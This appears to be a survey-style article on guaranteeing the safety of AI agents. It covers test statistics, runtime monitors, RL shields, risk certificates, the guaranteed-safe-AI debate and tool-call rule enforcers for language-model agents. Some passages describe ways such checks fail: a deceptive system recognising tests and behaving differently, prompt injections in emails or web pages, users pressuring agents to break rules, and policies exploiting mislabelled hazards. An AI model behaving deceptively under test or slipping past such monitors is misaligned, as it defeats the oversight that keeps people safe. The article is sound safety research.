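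*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The test supports this conclusion with 63% confidence, because a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would pass 37% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the hazard is the same at every step. Suppose the robot falls only on wet floors, and the floor was wet for 10,000 of the million test steps. The test then shows only that the hazard on a wet floor is at most about 3 in 10,000 per step, and the bound on the probability of a fall during 1,000 wet steps in a row is 26% instead of 0.3%. If the brakes wear out after two million steps, a test of one million steps with new brakes will not reveal the problem.

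Testing complete missions accounts for wear. If 299 independent missions of a million steps each end without a fall, the risk of a fall per mission is at most 1% with 95% confidence, even if the hazard rises during each mission. This bound applies only to later missions that take place under the same conditions as the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them. People can also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

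Another problem is that developers usually test many policies during training. A policy with a hazard of 3 in a million passes the million-step test 5% of the time. If a developer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The 95% confidence applies only to a policy chosen before the test and left unchanged afterwards.

### What a monitor can report

A runtime monitor reads the labels of a run as they arrive and reports when the labels so far determine whether a formula is true. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses four verdicts from earlier work on such monitors: permanently true, permanently false, true so far and false so far. Only the permanent verdicts hold for every possible continuation of the run.

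| Formula | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬*stairs* | No | Yes, at the first fall |
| F *office* | Yes, at the first delivery | No |
| ¬*office* U *charger* | Yes, if the robot reaches the charger first | Yes, if it enters the office first |
| GF *charger* | No | No |

Every run that violates a safety formula has a bad prefix, a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. A finite automaton can recognise all the bad prefixes, so a monitor can detect every violation as soon as the labels make it unavoidable. But the monitor can never confirm that G ¬*stairs* holds, and can only report "true so far" until a violation occurs. For F *office*, it can only report "false so far" until the robot reaches the office.

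A monitor can detect a violation without being able to prevent it. If the robot has driven onto a ramp that it can leave only by the stairs, a violation is already inevitable, but the monitor has not yet read the label *stairs*. The monitor is built from the formula and contains no information about the building. To intervene in time, it also needs a model of where each action can lead.

### Methods that guarantee infinite runs

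Several methods provide guarantees about infinite runs when such a model is available.

| Method | What it does | What it takes as known |
|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | Blocks every action that could make a violation possible | Which transitions are possible |
| Probabilistic shield | Keeps the total probability of a violation below a limit | Transition probabilities, or reliable bounds on them |
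| Model checking after training | Computes the satisfaction probability of a finished policy | Transition probabilities and the policy |
| Verified certificate | Bounds the risk with a function that a program can check state by state | Transition probabilities, or reliable bounds on them |

Alshiekh and others introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. To construct one for G ¬*stairs*, an algorithm starts with all the safe states and deletes every action that might lead out of this set. It then deletes the states that have no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the delivery robot's building, the algorithm deletes only the action of passing the stairwell. Any agent that starts in the hall and chooses from the remaining actions stays safe forever, even if it is untrained or acts at random. The agent might never deliver anything, because the shield enforces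 only the safety requirement.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that a classical shield never interferes with an agent that already meets the requirement with certainty. But it blocks any action with even a tiny avoidable risk, which may rule out most of the agent's useful actions. Relaxing the shield to allow each action that adds only a little risk does not limit the total risk. If the shield lets the robot pass the stairwell because one pass carries a risk of only 1%, the robot can keep passing until it falls.

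### Sharing out a limited risk

A probabilistic shield therefore has to keep track of the risk already taken. Heck and colleagues proved that, even so, no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and allow every safe policy. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two floors with equal probability. On each floor it can wait safely or take a route that certainly ends in a fall, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the bad route on only one of the floors stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both falls with probability 1. The shield's decision can depend only on the floor the robot has reached, not on what the policy would have done on the other, so it must either block one of the acceptable policies or allow the unacceptable one.

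Heck and colleagues also built an online shield that starts like a classical one. After each episode, it permits further risky choices if the total risk stays within the limit. Updating it mid-episode would break the guarantee, even if every version were safe on its own. The table gives results for agents that pursue reward without regard to safety. The percentages in brackets are the shares of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

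| Task | Risk limit | No shield | Classical shield | Shield that limits only the risk per step | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.047 (84%) |
| Drone delivery, small map | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |
| Drone delivery, large map | 0.05 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0 (16%) | 0.050 (25%) |

On the first two tasks, the shield that limits only the risk per step allowed every action, and the agent exceeded the risk limit. The online shield stayed within the limit on all three tasks, but on the large map it still blocked three quarters of the agent's choices. All of these shields use the exact transition probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does too, and it guarantees safety during and after training if the safety-relevant dynamics are known.

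*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact probabilities with ranges estimated from samples. Its shield gives the agent a violation budget, the maximum probability of a violation still allowed. At each step, the agent must assign a budget to each possible next state, and the expected value of these budgets may not exceed its current budget.

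Suppose the robot's budget is 0.05 and each pass of the stairwell has a risk of 0.01. The budget v that remains after a successful pass satisfies

0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · v = 0.05,

so v is about 0.040. After five passes, the robot has about 0.001 left, which does not cover a sixth. If the data show only that the risk is at most 0.02, the shield has to assume the worst and allows just two passes. More data can narrow the range and make the shield less restrictive.

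This shield allows every policy that is safe under all probabilities in the ranges, apart from a small loss when its risk bounds are not exact. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because the agent has to commit in advance. In the lift example, it must assign its whole budget to one floor before it knows where it will arrive.

### What the samples cannot supply

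Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that their estimates can never prove the absence of a transition. A shield based on samples alone could therefore never let the robot park permanently in a level bay, because the worst case would include a tiny chance of rolling away at every step. To avoid this, they assume that the designer knows either the graph of possible transitions or p_min.

With that assumption, they tested two variants each of a media streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman, drawing between 10 and 20,000 samples per state–action pair. They built each model so that it would contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. Their shields met the required satisfaction probability in the tests, while shields built from simple frequency estimates often missed it when samples were few. However, their shields led to lower reward when samples were few, and on one version of Pacman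 they could not construct a shield from the smallest samples.

The measured success rates are weak evidence by themselves, since each evaluation used 15 episodes and three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would leave a risk of up to 6.4% per episode at 95% confidence. Most of the assurance comes from the theorem, so its assumptions matter. The method also samples from a simulator. A physical robot that had to estimate the stairwell's danger by trying it would fall repeatedly before it had a shield.

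*ProSh* (2025) restricts the agent's choices without building a model. It uses a second value function, the backup critic, which it trains to estimate how safely the agent could continue. The formal guarantee depends on the backup critic's accuracy, and the theory covers only deterministic environments, so it excludes hazards that occur with small probability.

### Checking a policy after training

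A developer who has the transition table can also train without a shield and check the finished policy. A model checker can compute the exact probability that the policy violates the requirement by solving linear equations. For a robot that passes the stairwell three times and then always takes the detour, this probability is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Unlike an estimate from test runs, it covers the entire infinite run. But the check applies only to that policy, so the developer has to repeat it after any further training.

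Listing every state is impossible for a robot with continuous sensor readings. A certificate can replace the list. This is a function B that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each state and has two properties:

- B is 1 in every unsafe state.
- In every other state s, the expected value of B after the next step is at most B(s).

The probability of reaching an unsafe state is then at most B(start), the value of B at the start. To see why, suppose each run stops when it first becomes unsafe. The expected value of B never rises, so after any number of steps it is at most B(start). Runs that have become unsafe contribute 1 each to this average, so their share cannot exceed B(start). Since this holds for every number of steps, it holds for the infinite run.

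Suppose the robot starts on a landing whose only exit leads past the stairwell, and after that always takes the detour. Then B can be 0.01 on the landing, 0 on the main floor and 1 on the stairs. At the landing, the expected next value is 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.01, as required. The risk bounds that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use to build their shield have the same form, but take the worst case over all plausible probabilities.

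A neural network can learn a candidate for B, but checking it at sampled states is not enough. A verifier has to show that both conditions hold everywhere, and the second condition involves the transition probabilities. A parked robot shows what happens when these are uncertain. If it rolls away with probability r at each step, the second condition requires

B(bay) ≥ (1 − r) · B(bay) + r,

which simplifies to B(bay) ≥ 1 for every r above 0. A certificate can show that the bay is safe only if someone knows that r is exactly zero.

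### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building assurances of this kind for advanced AI systems, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model that describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes correct with enough computation. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" in the everyday sense, so a specification need not be a safety formula that a monitor could refute.

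They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. Testers may miss a failure, conditions change, and a deceptive system might recognise the test and behave differently. They compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Critics have focused on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem to the model, because someone still has to show that it matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend the effort on identifying threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson cites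 the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed but none that the landing would succeed. Dickson also expects any guarantees about the physical world to cover only short periods.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be imprecise and still be sound. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without predicting the temperature itself. The paper also proposes safeguards against errors in the model. A runtime monitor could compare observations with predictions and switch to a cautious backup controller if they diverge. Operators could also deploy a system for a limited period and shut it down unless the verifier approves another period. Alternatively, the verifier would only have to show that the backup controller can still recover the system after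 the next few steps.

The sampling barrier affects the world model when its builders have to infer it from data, but it doesn't affect writing the specification or checking a proof. A sound model inferred from a million uneventful steps has to allow a hazard of 3 in a million per step. This permits a strong guarantee for 1,000 steps but none for an endless run, so Dickson's expectation about short periods is right for models learned only from samples. Such a model is useful for limited deployments, but their risks add up. If each period of 1,000 steps has a risk of 0.3%, a thousand periods have a combined risk of 95%, unless new evidence lowers the bound.

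The other safeguards also depend on outside knowledge. A monitor helps if the model's errors show up in harmless ways first, but a robot may give no sign that its model has missed a gentle slope until it rolls down the stairs. A backup controller can provide lasting safety only if someone knows that it can reach a safe state. For a machine, that knowledge might be based on a mechanical brake or a locked door. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is harder to answer for an AI system that acts on whole societies, because nobody has a comparable list of what cannot happen in them.

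### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Some requirements avoid the barrier because they concern only the agent's own actions. A language-model agent acts by making tool calls, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. If a program checks every call before the call runs, the rule "never issue a refund without approval" can hold forever. This doesn't depend on how customers behave or on any probabilities, because no refund can happen unless the program allows the call. Because a customer-service session ends, these systems use rules defined over finite traces.

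Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system that enforces rules on an agent's tool calls. The rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and the contents of a database. For example, the agent may open an order only after it has identified the user and the order belongs to that user. Before each call, a constraint solver checks whether the record so far, with the new call added, can still comply with the rules. If it can't, the system makes the model generate another call. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call the system lets through keeps the record compliant.

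The tests covered 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives the share of runs that followed the rules and the share that also completed the task.

| Model and domain | Followed the rules: alone | With Agent-C | Also completed the task: alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
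| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The proof predicts the 100% figures, so it is more informative that enforcement did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the user tries to make the agent break the rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 23.5% of runs on these tasks and completed the harmful task in 29.4%. GPT-5 followed the rules in 70.6% and completed the harmful task in 3.9%. With Agent-C, both models followed the rules in every run and never completed the harmful task. The checks take time, however, and with the open model Qwen3-32B they raised the average for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

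Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, compiles their rules into automata. They compared it with two alternatives on customer-service procedures in seven domains, with 40 tasks per domain and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
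|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The judge was as safe as ContrAgent, but only because it also blocked most legitimate work. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting's safety fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98% because its checks do not depend on the model.

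A program that blocks an agent's calls cannot force the agent to make one. Suppose every refund requires a later confirmation. The agent can still send the confirmation at any time before the session ends, so no record of an unfinished session can show that the agent broke the rule. ContrAgent reminds the agent of the outstanding confirmation and records a failure if the session ends without it. A rule that requires the confirmation as the next action is easier to enforce, because the program can reject any other action.

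An agent can also cause harm without breaking any rule about tool calls. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that used instructions hidden in emails or web pages. Rules written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only made the agent give a misleading answer.

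### When the labels are wrong

All of these guarantees concern the labels assigned to states, which can be wrong. Yang and colleagues describe the labelling function as a classifier that decides which propositions hold in each state, and they assume in their theory that its output is correct. That assumption may be reasonable for *stairs*, but the classifier for a proposition such as "unsafe" may be a neural network that makes mistakes.

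Missed hazards weaken the evidence from tests. If the classifier detects only half of all violations, a million steps without an alarm bound the true hazard at 6 in a million instead of 3. Systematic mistakes are worse. If the classifier never detects the stairs in the dark, a policy that sends the robot down them every night can satisfy G ¬*unsafe* according to the labels. Training may even favour such a policy if the stairs are a short cut.

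False alarms cause a different problem on infinite runs. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports danger once in 10,000 steps on average, whatever the robot does. The chance of a false alarm is about 10% over 1,000 steps and 100% over an infinite run. The labelled formula therefore has a satisfaction probability of 0 under every policy, which makes every policy optimal, even one that drives the robot down the stairs.

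A guarantee about the labels limits real violations only when combined with a bound on missed violations. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the probability of an alarm plus the probability that the robot enters an unsafe state and no alarm ever follows. An engineer has to estimate the second probability for the policy the robot follows, because a classifier's accuracy on an ordinary test set may not apply to the places a trained policy steers the robot toward.

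Language models are unreliable judges of temporal rules. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, which uses a language model to decide whether each call follows a written policy. With Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, 77% of runs followed the rules, compared with 38% for the agent alone. But the share that also completed the task fell from 26% to 10%. In one case, DynaGuard let the agent disclose an order to a user it had not identified.

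Xiao and colleagues avoid such judgements by using propositions that a program can test exactly, such as the name of a tool or the amount of a refund. This makes the verdicts repeatable but limits what the rules can express. For one benchmark, they wrote 37 rules based on tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that depended on facts in the database. On another benchmark, where the task is to judge whether recorded behaviour was unsafe in a broader sense, ContrAgent missed 13% of the unsafe records because recognising them required understanding what the actions meant.
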